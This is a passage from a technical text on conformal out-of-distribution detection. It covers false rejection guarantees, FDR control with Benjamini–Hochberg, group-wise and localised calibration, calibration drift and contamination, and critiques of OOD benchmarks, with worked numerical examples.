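An engineer who needs only one cutoff can use the beta law to choose a safer one. To keep the false rejection rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets, the detector should use the 41st-lowest calibration score instead of the 50th with 1,000 examples, and the second-lowest instead of the fifth with 100. The average false rejection rates are then 4.1% and 2.0%, respectively.

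With a lower cutoff, the detector also catches fewer OOD inputs. Suppose the scores of valid and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2.49 apart. A detector with a false rejection rate of 5% catches 80% of OOD inputs. At a rate of 4.1% it catches 77%, and at 2.0% it catches 67%.

The safer cutoff comes with a guarantee for only one threshold, chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues construct *calibration-conditional p-values*, which extend the guarantee to all thresholds at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the chance that a valid input's adjusted p-value is at or below t is at most t for every t between 0 and 1.

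The method starts from n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from lowest to highest. It finds upper limits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th number is at most bᵢ for every i. It then replaces an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

Several sets of limits meet this condition. One set, based on a generalized Simes inequality, is designed to raise small p-values as little as possible. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it raises a p-value of 25/1,001 (about 0.025) to 0.0377, and the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. At α = 0.05, a detector with these adjusted p-values rejects an input only if its ordinary p-value is at most 33/1,001 (about 0.033). In the normal example, this lowers the detection rate from 80% to about 74%.

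With the Simes limits, the cutoff on the ordinary p-value for rejection at α = 0.05 stays at or below about 0.0375, even with very large calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also find limits by simulation, and with those the cutoff approaches 0.05 as the calibration set grows.

Novello and colleagues apply the same correction to the AUROC. They replace each false rejection rate on the curve with its upper limit, which moves the curve to the right and reduces the area under it. With δ = 0.01, this lowered the AUROC of 18 detection methods by 0.8 to 2.0 points on benchmarks built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour score, for example, fell from 90.70% to 89.69% on CIFAR-10 when the OOD images were similar to the valid ones. On ADBench, the corrections varied more and were generally larger, because many of its datasets have fewer test examples.

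The corrected AUROC is a conservative estimate but no more accurate than the uncorrected one. It accounts for sampling error in the valid images but not in the OOD images. Still, researchers often claim to improve on a previous method by a fraction of a point, which is less than the correction.

### At least one false rejection in a batch

A detector that checks many inputs will almost certainly reject some valid ones. If valid inputs had independent p-values and each had a 5% chance of being rejected, the chance of at least one false rejection among m of them would be 1 − 0.95ᵐ. That is 40% for 10 inputs and 99.4% for 100. But inputs that share a calibration set do not have independent p-values, because a cutoff that is too high affects them all.

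The exact chance follows from ranks. As Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, explain, the joint distribution of valid inputs' p-values is the same for every dataset and every score without ties. Pool the n calibration scores with the scores of the m valid inputs. The detector makes no false rejection only if the l lowest scores in the pool all belong to calibration examples. Since every order is equally likely, this has probability

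n/(n + m) × (n − 1)/(n + m − 1) × … × (n − l + 1)/(n + m − l + 1).

With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false rejection in a batch of 100 valid inputs is 99.2%. With 100 calibration examples, it is 97.0%. The chance is lower because false rejections occur together more often, so more batches have none.

To limit the chance of rejecting any valid input in a batch to 5%, the detector needs a very low cutoff. At the lowest cutoff available, it rejects only inputs that score below all n calibration examples. The chance of at least one false rejection in a batch of m valid inputs is then m/(n + m), so n must be at least 19 times m. A batch of 100 needs 1,900 calibration examples, and a batch of 10,000 needs 190,000.

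Dependence causes more trouble when a user combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Fisher's method, a standard test for this, adds up the logarithms of p-values that are supposed to be independent. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two valid inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). This correlation is tiny, but its effect adds up over a large batch. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed to give 5% false alarms gives 20.5% on average, and for one calibration set in ten the rate is about 72% or higher. Bates and colleagues also provide a corrected version of the test.

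### Why most rejected inputs can be valid

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, and 1% of them are OOD. A detector with a false rejection rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80% produces these results:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Valid inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 rejected inputs, 495 (86%) are valid. The guarantee still holds, because the detector rejected only 5% of the valid inputs. There are 99 times as many valid inputs as OOD inputs, so 5% of the valid inputs is far more than 80% of the OOD inputs.

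If π is the share of OOD inputs and D the detection rate, the share of rejected inputs that are valid is

(1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + πD].

A better score cannot solve this problem at the same α. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, 83% of the inputs it rejected would be valid. Reducing that share to 20% while catching 80% of the OOD inputs would require an α of about 0.002, and only an excellent score would catch that many at that α.

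### Choosing α from the costs of the errors

Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the right α depends on the consequences of acting on false alarms. With known costs, an engineer can calculate it. Let c_F be the cost of a false rejection and c_M the cost of a missed OOD input. The expected cost per input is

(1 − π) α c_F + π (1 − D) c_M.

Raising α increases the first part and reduces the second, because D rises with α. A small increase in α is worthwhile if it raises D by more than (1 − π)c_F/(πc_M) times the increase in α.

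In the normal example, D rises about 2.7 times as fast as α near α = 0.05. With 99 valid inputs for every OOD input, each additional OOD input caught therefore costs about 36 additional false rejections. So α = 0.05 is the best choice only if missing an OOD input is about 36 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. Other cost ratios give different answers for the same 10,000 inputs:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false rejection | Best α | Valid inputs rejected (of 9,900) | OOD inputs caught (of 100) | Share of rejected inputs that are valid |
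|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 27 | 27% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 150 | 63 | 71% |
| 36 | 5% | 495 | 80 | 86% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 1,066 | 89 | 92% |

A high share of valid inputs among rejections is therefore not always a mistake. If a false rejection only means that a person glances at a photograph, while a missed OOD input can damage a machine, checking a dozen valid inputs for each OOD one may be sensible. If both errors cost the same, the detector is barely worth having, because it reduces the total cost only from 100, the cost of accepting everything, to about 83.

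The base rate matters as much as the costs. If 10% of inputs were OOD instead of 1%, a cost ratio of 10 would justify an α of about 11% instead of 1.5%.

The calibration set contains no OOD inputs, so it can't be used to estimate π or the relation between D and α. An engineer has to estimate both from past incidents or test data, and should repeat the calculation for several plausible values. A very low α also needs a large calibration set, with at least 999 examples for α = 0.001.

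### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

When inputs arrive in batches, the detector can adapt its cutoff to each batch. A batch with many OOD inputs usually has an excess of small p-values, which justifies a higher cutoff. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure sets the cutoff this way to control the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of rejected inputs that are valid. This share counts as zero if nothing in the batch is rejected.

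For m inputs and an FDR target q, the procedure takes these steps:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Reject the k inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

Suppose there are ten inputs, q = 0.2, and the four lowest p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.08, with the rest above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The procedure rejects all four inputs because the fourth p-value meets its limit, even though the third is above its limit.

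The limits come from estimating what share of the rejected inputs are valid. If the detector rejects every input with a p-value at or below t, it should reject at most about mt valid inputs. If it rejects k inputs in total, the estimated share of those that are valid is mt/k, which is at most q when t is at most kq/m.

The usual proof assumes independent p-values, but BH also works under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, this means that a higher p-value for one valid input must not make higher p-values for the other inputs less likely. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have this property when the scores are continuous and the valid inputs are independent of one another and of the other data. The property holds because unusually high calibration scores lower the p-values of all test inputs, and low ones raise them. BH therefore keeps the FDR at or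 below q times the share of valid inputs in the batch.

Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on Shuttle, a standard anomaly detection dataset. They used 1,000 calibration examples and an isolation forest, which scores inputs by how easily random splits separate them from the rest. With q = 0.2, 18% of the rejected inputs were valid, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

The result is much weaker when OOD inputs are rare and harder to distinguish. In the normal example with 10,000 inputs, BH with q = 0.2 and a very large calibration set would reject about 27 inputs, 5 of them valid. This lowers the share of rejected inputs that are valid from 86% to about 20%, but it also lowers the detection rate from 80% to about 22%.

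### The limit set by the smallest p-value

With a smaller calibration set of 1,000 examples, BH would usually reject nothing here. The smallest possible p-value would be 1/1,001, and BH can reject inputs with this p-value only if kq/m is at least as large, which requires k to be at least 50. At least 50 of the 10,000 inputs would therefore have to score below every calibration example. On average only about 34 would, 24 of them OOD and 10 valid. Making one of these inputs stranger would not help, because its p-value is already as low as possible.

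If k inputs share the smallest p-value, BH can reject them only if n + 1 is at least m/(kq). At q = 0.2, rejecting a single extreme input in a batch of m = 10,000 would require at least n = 49,999 calibration examples. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on an accurate model of the data can do better when strong signals are rare.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe two ways to get finer p-values from the same data. The first is to train several detectors on different parts of the data, using cross-validation or bootstrap methods, so that the same examples can be used for both training and calibration. The guarantees for these methods differ from the exact guarantee for a single split. The second is to fit a kernel density estimate to the calibration scores and calculate p-values from it. These p-values can be arbitrarily small, but they depend on how well the estimate fits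 the extreme scores, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What stricter control costs in detection

The FDR is also an average over calibration sets. To see how much it varies, Bates and colleagues repeatedly split seven benchmark datasets into training, calibration and test data. They applied BH with q = 0.2 and a correction for the estimated share of valid inputs, using first ordinary and then calibration-conditional p-values with δ = 0.1. Five of the datasets gave these results:

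| Dataset | FDR exceeded by one split in ten: ordinary | Same: adjusted | Average detection rate: ordinary | Same: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusion) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

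With ordinary p-values, the average FDR was close to or below the target on all five datasets, but an unlucky split could give 23% to 29%. The adjustment lowered these figures to about the target or below. It barely reduced the detection rate on Shuttle, where anomalies are easy to detect, but removed most of it on Digits and Mammography. The higher minimum p-value helps explain such losses. With 1,000 calibration examples and the Simes limits, the minimum is 0.0046, so BH can't reject any inputs in the batch of 10,000 unless it rejects at least 230, compared with 50 for ordinary p-values.

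### Limits on the share of valid inputs in one batch

Even with an ideal calibration set and an FDR of 20%, the share of rejected inputs that are valid can be above or below 20% in a particular batch. The guarantee also applies only if the user chooses q before seeing the data, but in practice a user who gets too few rejections may raise q and try again.

Song and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the actual share of rejected inputs that are valid. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for every cutoff at once, so the user can look at the results before choosing a cutoff. Because the joint distribution of valid inputs' p-values is known, the method can simulate many batches of them and use these to find a curve that limits how many valid inputs have p-values at or below each cutoff. If the curve's value is 30 at some cutoff and the detector rejects 120 inputs there, at most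 a quarter of the rejected inputs are valid.

Two refinements make the limit tighter. The first estimates an upper limit on the number of valid inputs in the batch, which helps when many inputs are OOD. The second uses the fact that raising the cutoff cannot add more false rejections than it adds rejections in total.

In simulations with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, 10% of them OOD, the limit held at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. Song and colleagues also used the method to select strongly binding pairs from a dataset of 30,060 pairs of drugs and biological targets, where a false selection was a pair that did not bind strongly. The limit held in 92 of 100 runs.

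On the same data, they imitated a user who starts BH at q = 0.05 and raises it in steps of 0.05 until it selects at least 5% of the pairs. The final q was often lower than the actual share of false selections, while the simultaneous limit stayed above that share. The limit can be quite loose at any single cutoff because it has to hold at every cutoff at once.

### Using information about when and where OOD inputs occur

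BH treats all inputs in a batch alike, but OOD inputs may be concentrated at certain times or places. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses such patterns to catch more OOD inputs at the same FDR. The method divides each p-value by a weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem more common. Weighted p-values no longer have the usual guarantee, so the method needs a second calibration step.

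For this step, each test input gets a partner from a separate set of valid examples, and both get the same weight. If the test input is valid, it and its partner are equally likely to have the lower weighted p-value. If it is OOD, it should usually have the lower one. The number of partners that win with a value at or below a cutoff therefore estimates how many valid test inputs win there. The method chooses the highest cutoff at which

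(1 + number of winning partners) / (number of winning test inputs)

is at most q, and rejects the winning test inputs. Sun and colleagues prove that this keeps the FDR at or below q, provided that swapping a test input with its partner does not change the weights.

The method was tested on network traffic with 1,000 attacks among either 8,000 to 10,000 or 24,000 to 26,000 harmless connections. The weights depended on the hour of the day, since attacks were concentrated in certain hours and absent at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. With q = 0.05, the method caught more attacks than a comparable method that ignored the time, and the improvement was larger when attacks were rarer.

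The method needs a partner for every test input, which uses up a lot of valid data. Sun and colleagues had 30,000 valid examples. In the tests with rarer attacks, they used 25,000 to 27,000 as partners, which left only 1,500 to 2,500 each for training and calibration. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method must also reject either at least 20 inputs or none at q = 0.05.

The weights also make false rejections more likely at hours with many attacks, when a harmless connection can be rejected for a less unusual score than at a quiet hour.

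## Which valid inputs are rejected

A 5% limit on false rejections is an average over all valid inputs, so a detector can meet it while rejecting one kind of valid input almost every time. A detector that uses a density score rejects valid inputs where valid data are sparsest. These inputs often belong to a recognizable group, such as a rare species or photographs taken at night.

### A rare group can use up the whole allowance

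Suppose 95% of valid inputs come from a dense group, which is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1. The other 5% come from a sparse group, distributed around 100 with standard deviation 20. With exact densities and α = 0.05, a detector with a single threshold rejects almost the whole sparse group:

| | One threshold for all inputs | A separate threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|
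| Dense group rejected | 0.06% | 5% |
| Sparse group rejected | 98.9% | 5% |
| All valid inputs rejected | 5% | 5% |
| Total length of the accepted region | 7.4 | 82.3 |

The density in the sparse group never exceeds 0.001, because its few members are spread over a wide range. In the dense group, only inputs more than about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre have a density that low.

This follows from the minimum-volume property. Accepting 95% of the sparse group requires an interval 78 units long, so the smallest region leaves that group out. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over the line, the detector with separate thresholds would accept 11 times as many of them.

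The overall guarantee gives large groups some protection. A group that makes up a share w of valid inputs adds w times its own rejection rate to the overall rate, and this product cannot exceed α. The group's average rejection rate is therefore at most α/w. At α = 0.05, that limit is 10% for a group containing half of all valid inputs and 20% for a group containing a quarter. For a group containing 5% or less, the limit is 100% or more, so the guarantee gives no protection.

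Other scores can also give uneven coverage across classes. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023), Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photographs so that 90% of its label sets would contain the true label. Overall, 89.8% did, but the rate was 99.2% for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs.

### Calibrating each group separately

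The usual remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, extends the class thresholds of Hechtlinger and colleagues to any kind of group, so that the average false rejection rate is at most α in each group. If the detector can observe the group, such as the time of day, it uses that group's threshold instead of testing the input against every group.

Calibrating each group separately requires more calibration data. As with classes, if a group has fewer than 19 calibration examples, the detector can never reject an input that appears to belong to it at α = 0.05, even if the input is OOD. For a group that makes up 5% of valid inputs, an engineer needs about 380 calibration examples in total to expect 19 from the group.

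Rates in small groups also vary widely from one calibration set to another. To reduce this variation, Ding and colleagues share thresholds among classes with similar scores:

1. Set aside part of the calibration data and summarize each class by several quantiles of its scores.
2. Group classes with similar quantiles into clusters.
3. Use the remaining calibration data to set one threshold for each cluster.

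The guarantee then holds on average within each cluster, and for each class only if all classes in a cluster have the same score distribution. Classes with too few examples to place in a cluster get a threshold calibrated on all classes together, so the rarest classes again have no guarantee of their own.

### Comparing boxes with similar boxes

Object detectors provide a natural set of groups. They draw a box around each object in an image and assign it a class, even if the object belongs to no known class. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) divides boxes into eight groups by size and by whether they touch the edge of the image. Its method, PLUM, measures how far the network's features inside a box are from those of the known classes. It then adjusts this distance for box size within the group and ranks it only among valid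 boxes of that group.

Using separate thresholds for small and large boxes can also improve detection. In a simplified example, half the boxes are small and half are large. The distance score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean for valid boxes is 10 if they are small and 0 if they are large. OOD boxes score 2 units higher on average than valid boxes of the same size. A single threshold that rejects 5% of valid boxes rejects 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones. It catches 76% of small OOD boxes but no large ones, or 38% overall. Separate thresholds that each reject 5% of the valid boxes in their group catch 64% of OOD boxes in both groups.

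Separate thresholds help here because each OOD box is unusual for its size, whereas they made results worse in the earlier example because OOD inputs were spread over the whole line.

Lee and colleagues tested the grouping on a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, with two image collections as valid data. The ranges below cover the eight groups at a target of 5% false rejections. The share of OOD boxes accepted is measured where the detector accepts 95% of valid boxes:

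| Valid data | Ranking | False rejections by group | OOD boxes accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | all boxes together | 0.05% to 20.1% | 80.2% | 0.742 |
| PASCAL-VOC | by size and edge contact | 0.8% to 7.4% | 41.1% | 0.918 |
| BDD100K | all boxes together | 0% to 36.6% | 38.8% | 0.944 |
| BDD100K | by size and edge contact | 2.6% to 5.3% | 22.0% | 0.959 |

On BDD100K, grouping boxes by size alone still left one group with a false rejection rate of 36.2%, because boxes cut off by the edge of the image score differently from whole ones.

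Some of the gain in detection may come from the background rather than the objects. With PASCAL-VOC as valid data and OpenImages as OOD data, PLUM could partly distinguish the two datasets using only background patches with no detected object (AUROC 0.735).

### No useful guarantee at every single input

Dividing groups until each one holds a single kind of input cannot give a useful guarantee without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why for prediction sets, which predict an unknown quantity from known ones. A set that must meet its coverage target at every value of the known quantities, under every possible distribution, is too large to be informative. Lecture slides by Candès credit Vovk with a 2012 theorem that such a set has infinite expected size.

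Similar reasoning applies to an OOD detector. Suppose a detector built from 1,000 valid examples rejects a particular input x with probability 80%. If the distribution of valid inputs is changed so that one in a million is x, then x is a valid input. The chance that this change affects any of the 1,000 examples is at most 0.1%, so the detector still rejects x at least 79.9% of the time.

The same argument works if x is one valid input in a trillion. If a detector were guaranteed to reject each valid input at most 5% of the time under any distribution, it would have to reject every input, valid or not, at most 5% of the time, and so would be no better at detection than a random score.

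A weaker guarantee limits the rejection rate to α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of valid inputs. Slides by Barber give a trivial method, which is to lower the overall level from α to αδ. The bound for a group with share w is then αδ/w, which is at most α when w ≥ δ. With α = δ = 0.05, the overall level is 0.0025, which requires at least 399 calibration examples. In the previous section's example, where the scores of valid and OOD inputs are normal with means 2.49 apart, the lower level reduces the detection rate from 80% to 37%.

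For prediction sets, Candès states that no method can avoid this drawback, because any method that covers all such groups must also have an overall miss rate of at most αδ. The drawback is smaller for the calibration in the previous two subsections because it protects only groups chosen in advance.

Another solution is to make assumptions about the distribution. If nearby inputs behave similarly, local estimates can approach the target at each input as the sample grows. A guarantee for one particular calibration set does not solve the problem because it still averages over new inputs, as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes.

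### Localised p-values

Localised methods use degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find values that are unusual in context. For example, 300 bicycle rentals in an hour may be ordinary at 8 a.m. but strange at 3 a.m.

Their method starts with a nonconformity score, such as the difference between actual and predicted rentals. It then takes two further steps:

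1. For the new input and every calibration example, estimate how high its score is among examples from similar hours. A kernel gives nearby hours more weight.
2. Rank the new input's local result among the local results of the calibration examples, and convert this rank to a conformal p-value.

The local result from step 1 is not a valid p-value by itself. Step 2 restores the usual bound because the method treats the new input and the calibration examples alike. The method also uses the other test inputs to improve the local estimates, with weights meant to correct for any OOD inputs among them.

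Wu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary conformal p-values and an earlier localised method. The target was that at most 20% of rejected inputs should be valid on average. With prediction errors as scores, the results were:

| Data | Method | Average share of rejected inputs that were valid | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | ordinary | 14.5% | 25.8% |
| Bicycle rentals | earlier localised | 23.8% | 39.3% |
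| Bicycle rentals | new localised | 15.8% | 57.3% |
| House prices | ordinary | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| House prices | earlier localised | 16.8% | 61.5% |
| House prices | new localised | 15.2% | 79.2% |

Both tests suited localisation. The anomalous rental counts were made by adding an amount that depended on the hour. The anomalous houses were the 10% with the largest prediction errors in each type of neighbourhood, expensive and cheap, and the method localised by neighbourhood type.

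The guarantee still holds only on average over all hours, consistent with the impossibility result. It also requires each context to be as common in the test data as in the calibration data, although the method still worked in experiments with some departures from this. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that kernels become inefficient when the context has many dimensions, so the approach does not carry over easily to raw images.

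### Calibrating a density on its own training points

Uneven rejection is compatible with the guarantee, but the overall false rejection rate can also exceed α if an engineer breaks the conditions of the proof, for example by fitting a kernel density estimate and calibrating it on the same points.

Each training point's own kernel adds s = K(0)/(n hᵈ) to the density estimate at that point. Every calibration score is therefore at least s, and so is the cutoff. A new valid input has no kernel of its own, so its score is too low by comparison. The detector can accept it only if the kernels of other points add up to at least s at that input.

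For standard normal data in d dimensions and a bell-shaped kernel, the average estimate at a new valid input, divided by s, is

n × (h² / (2 + h²))^(d/2).

A quantity that is never negative can reach s with a probability of at most its average divided by s. This formula is therefore an upper limit on the share of valid inputs that the detector accepts. With h = 0.5, it simplifies to n/3ᵈ. For 1,000 training points and α = 0.05, the results are:

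| Dimensions | Valid inputs rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 5.1% |
| 7 | at least 54% |
| 8 | at least 84% |
| 10 | at least 98% |

The problem gets worse as the dimension d increases because the height of each bump is proportional to 1/hᵈ. When h = 0.5, this height doubles with each added dimension. Other training points also become less likely to lie close to a new input.

A separate calibration set avoids the problem, as does the augmented method of Lei and colleagues. Leaving out each training point's own kernel when computing its score removes most of the bias, but the exact conformal guarantee no longer applies.

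Neural networks can cause a milder version of the problem, because they may fit their training images better than new ones. The reference boxes for PLUM came from images used to train the object detector, but not from those used to calculate the class averages. Lee and colleagues prove that the excess over α in a group is at most the largest gap, over the range of low scores, between the share of new valid boxes below a given score and the share of reference boxes below it. On validation images, this gap was at most 5.2 percentage points in any group, compared with up to 49.1 points when the reference set mixed all groups.

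### When valid inputs change after calibration

The guarantee also fails if the distribution of valid inputs drifts after calibration, as with the faces from IMDB-Wiki. Suppose valid inputs are standard normal during calibration, so the density detector accepts values between −1.96 and 1.96. The false rejection rate rises from 5% to 7.9% if their mean later moves to 0.5, and to 17% if it moves to 1.

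Small changes can add up in high dimensions. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 coordinates, the OOD inputs had a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, and the density test rejected 98% of them. If a new camera caused the same change and the user still wanted to accept its images, those rejections would be false.

The false rejection rate can rise even if no new kind of input appears. In the example with the dense and sparse groups, suppose the sparse group grows from 5% to 20% of valid inputs. The single threshold still rejects nearly all of it, so the overall rate rises to about 20%. Separate thresholds for each group prevent this, because if the rate is at most 5% within each group, it is at most 5% for any mixture of them.

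When an engineer knows how the distribution has changed, another remedy is the weighted version of conformal prediction proposed by Tibshirani, Candès and colleagues. Each example's weight is proportional to how common inputs like it are now, divided by how common they were before. In the two-group example, calibration examples from the sparse group would get a weight of 4 and the others about 0.84. The detector would then reject about a quarter of the sparse group, which is 5% of all valid inputs under the new mixture.

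The weights are hard to estimate for OOD detection. The new input's own weight also counts towards its p-value, so an input that is common now but was almost absent during calibration gets a p-value close to 1. If the engineer estimates the weights from recent inputs and many of those are OOD, the detector will start to accept OOD inputs like them.

### OOD examples in the calibration set

Errors in the calibration data usually make the detector reject fewer valid inputs. If some calibration examples are actually OOD, they tend to have low conformity scores, which lower the cutoff. The detector then also catches fewer OOD inputs.

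Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, calculate the size of the effect. Suppose the calibration set contains n₀ valid examples and n₁ OOD examples, and let r be the average share of these OOD examples that score below the cutoff. The false rejection rate is then at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (r − α).

With 970 valid and 30 OOD examples, α = 0.05 and r = 0.8, the limit on false rejections is 2.7%. If the score ranks OOD inputs above valid ones, as image likelihoods can, r is 0 and the limit rises to 5.15%. A small amount of contamination therefore cannot raise false rejections much, even in the worst case.

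Bashari and colleagues measured the loss with CIFAR-10 as valid data and six other image collections as sources of OOD images. They tried three ways of handling a contaminated calibration set at α = 0.01. Their averages over the six collections were:

| OOD share of calibration set | False rejections: no cleaning | Same: lowest scores removed | Same: 50 lowest scores checked | Detection with a clean set, relative to no cleaning |
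|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.55 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.96 times |

Removing the lowest-scoring examples without checking them is dangerous. Some of the removed examples were valid, even though the number removed matched the true number of OOD examples. Valid inputs then looked more alike in the remaining set than they were, and the cutoff became too high. The valid inputs lost this way are the ones a density detector already rejects most often.

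A better method is to have a person check the 50 lowest-scoring examples and remove only those that are OOD. This recovered all or most of the lost detection while keeping false rejections at or below about 1%. Checking 50 randomly chosen examples and calibrating only on those detected no OOD inputs, because a calibration set that small cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.01.

### Disputes over what counts as valid

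A false rejection rate depends on which inputs the user calls valid. Three photographs of animals illustrate the difficulty for a classifier of cats and dogs:

| Input | Does it come from the calibration distribution? | Does it have a correct label among the known classes? |
|---|---|---|
| A common dog breed under new lighting | not if the calibration data lack such lighting | yes |
| A rare dog breed | yes, if the source of the calibration data sometimes includes it | yes |
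| A horse | no | no |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases. New lighting is a *covariate shift*, which changes the input but not its correct label. A horse is a *semantic shift*, because no known label fits. The rare breed may be an outlier without any shift in distribution.

The conformal guarantee covers the rare breed only as part of an average, so the detector could reject that breed almost every time, as it does the sparse group in the first example. The guarantee doesn't cover the dog under new lighting, although many users would want the detector to accept it. Li and colleagues argue that in such cases a classifier should often learn to cope with the change instead of flagging it.

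Benchmarks can also mislabel valid images as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that Bitterwolf and colleagues found images of known classes in widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet (*In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, 2023). In some sets, these made up more than half the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues released a hand-checked replacement called NINCO.

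Valid images mislabeled as OOD distort the measured detection rate. Suppose half the images in an OOD test set are valid, and a detector rejects 80% of the true OOD images and 5% of the valid ones. Its measured detection rate would be 42.5%. A detector that rejected the same share of true OOD images but more of the valid ones would score higher.

Balachandran found a related error in a test on scanned documents. The test counted memos as OOD, although the model had been trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of valid documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. After the model was retrained without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

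### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors fail for a more basic reason than bad benchmarks: they don't do what a detector should, which is estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on a classifier's features measure how far those features are from the training features, and scores based on its predictions measure uncertainty about the label.

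A classifier's features and label uncertainty may not show whether an input is out of distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as OOD inputs. The AUROC was only 0.537, because training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Valid ImageNet photographs that show several objects often have uncertain labels, and scores based on label uncertainty separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

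Density has a similar problem, because a low density of valid inputs in a region does not show that OOD inputs are more common there. Li and colleagues illustrate this with valid inputs from a normal distribution centred at 0 and OOD inputs from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact density of valid inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.921 because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie.

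But the wrong model does better only because the OOD inputs are on the right. At α = 0.05, it detects 64% of them, compared with 52% for the exact density. If the OOD inputs were centred at −2 instead, the exact density would still detect 52%, while the wrong model would detect almost none. The example is a good argument for using any available knowledge about OOD inputs, but a weak argument against using density without such knowledge.

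Balachandran replies that some apparent failures come from faulty tests and disappear when the test is corrected, as with the memos. But the paper also supports Li and colleagues. In 19 corrected settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled valid and OOD examples separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without OOD examples matched it.

The work on object detection suggests that using features from an earlier layer is a partial remedy. On PASCAL-VOC, PLUM had an AUROC of 0.930 with features from just before the layers built for the known classes, but only 0.650 with features from a later layer. This supports the diagnosis that a classifier can discard the information that distinguishes unfamiliar objects, though earlier layers of the same network may still contain it.

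Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input is OOD. A conformal p-value does not estimate this probability, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance that the input is OOD. Estimating that probability requires assumptions about how common OOD inputs are and what they look like.

Training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else" can supply this information, but Li and colleagues found that it works only for OOD inputs similar to the examples in that class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice.

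## How the choice of conformity score changes the trade-off

An engineer who knows something about likely OOD inputs can build that knowledge into the score. Novello and colleagues point out that every score comes with the same guarantee. At a fixed α, the choice of score therefore affects which valid inputs the detector rejects and how many OOD inputs it catches, but not the bound on average false rejections. A poor score leads the detector to reject more valid inputs only when the user raises α to make up for missed detections, but the increase can be very large.

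### The best score for a known kind of OOD input

If we know both the density p(x) of valid inputs and the density q(x) of OOD inputs, the best conformity score is the ratio p(x)/q(x). The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all detectors that reject at most a share α of valid inputs, the one that rejects the inputs with the lowest ratios catches the most OOD inputs.

The proof uses the same exchange argument as the minimum-volume property, with OOD probability in place of volume. If the detector accepts inputs whose ratio p/q is at least t, then q is at most p/t inside the accepted region and above p/t outside it. Replacing part of the region with an outside part that contains as large a share of valid inputs therefore cannot reduce the share of OOD inputs accepted.

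If the OOD density q is constant, the ratio p/q ranks inputs exactly as the in-distribution density p does. Plain density is therefore the best score when OOD inputs are evenly spread, but usually not when they are distributed in other ways.

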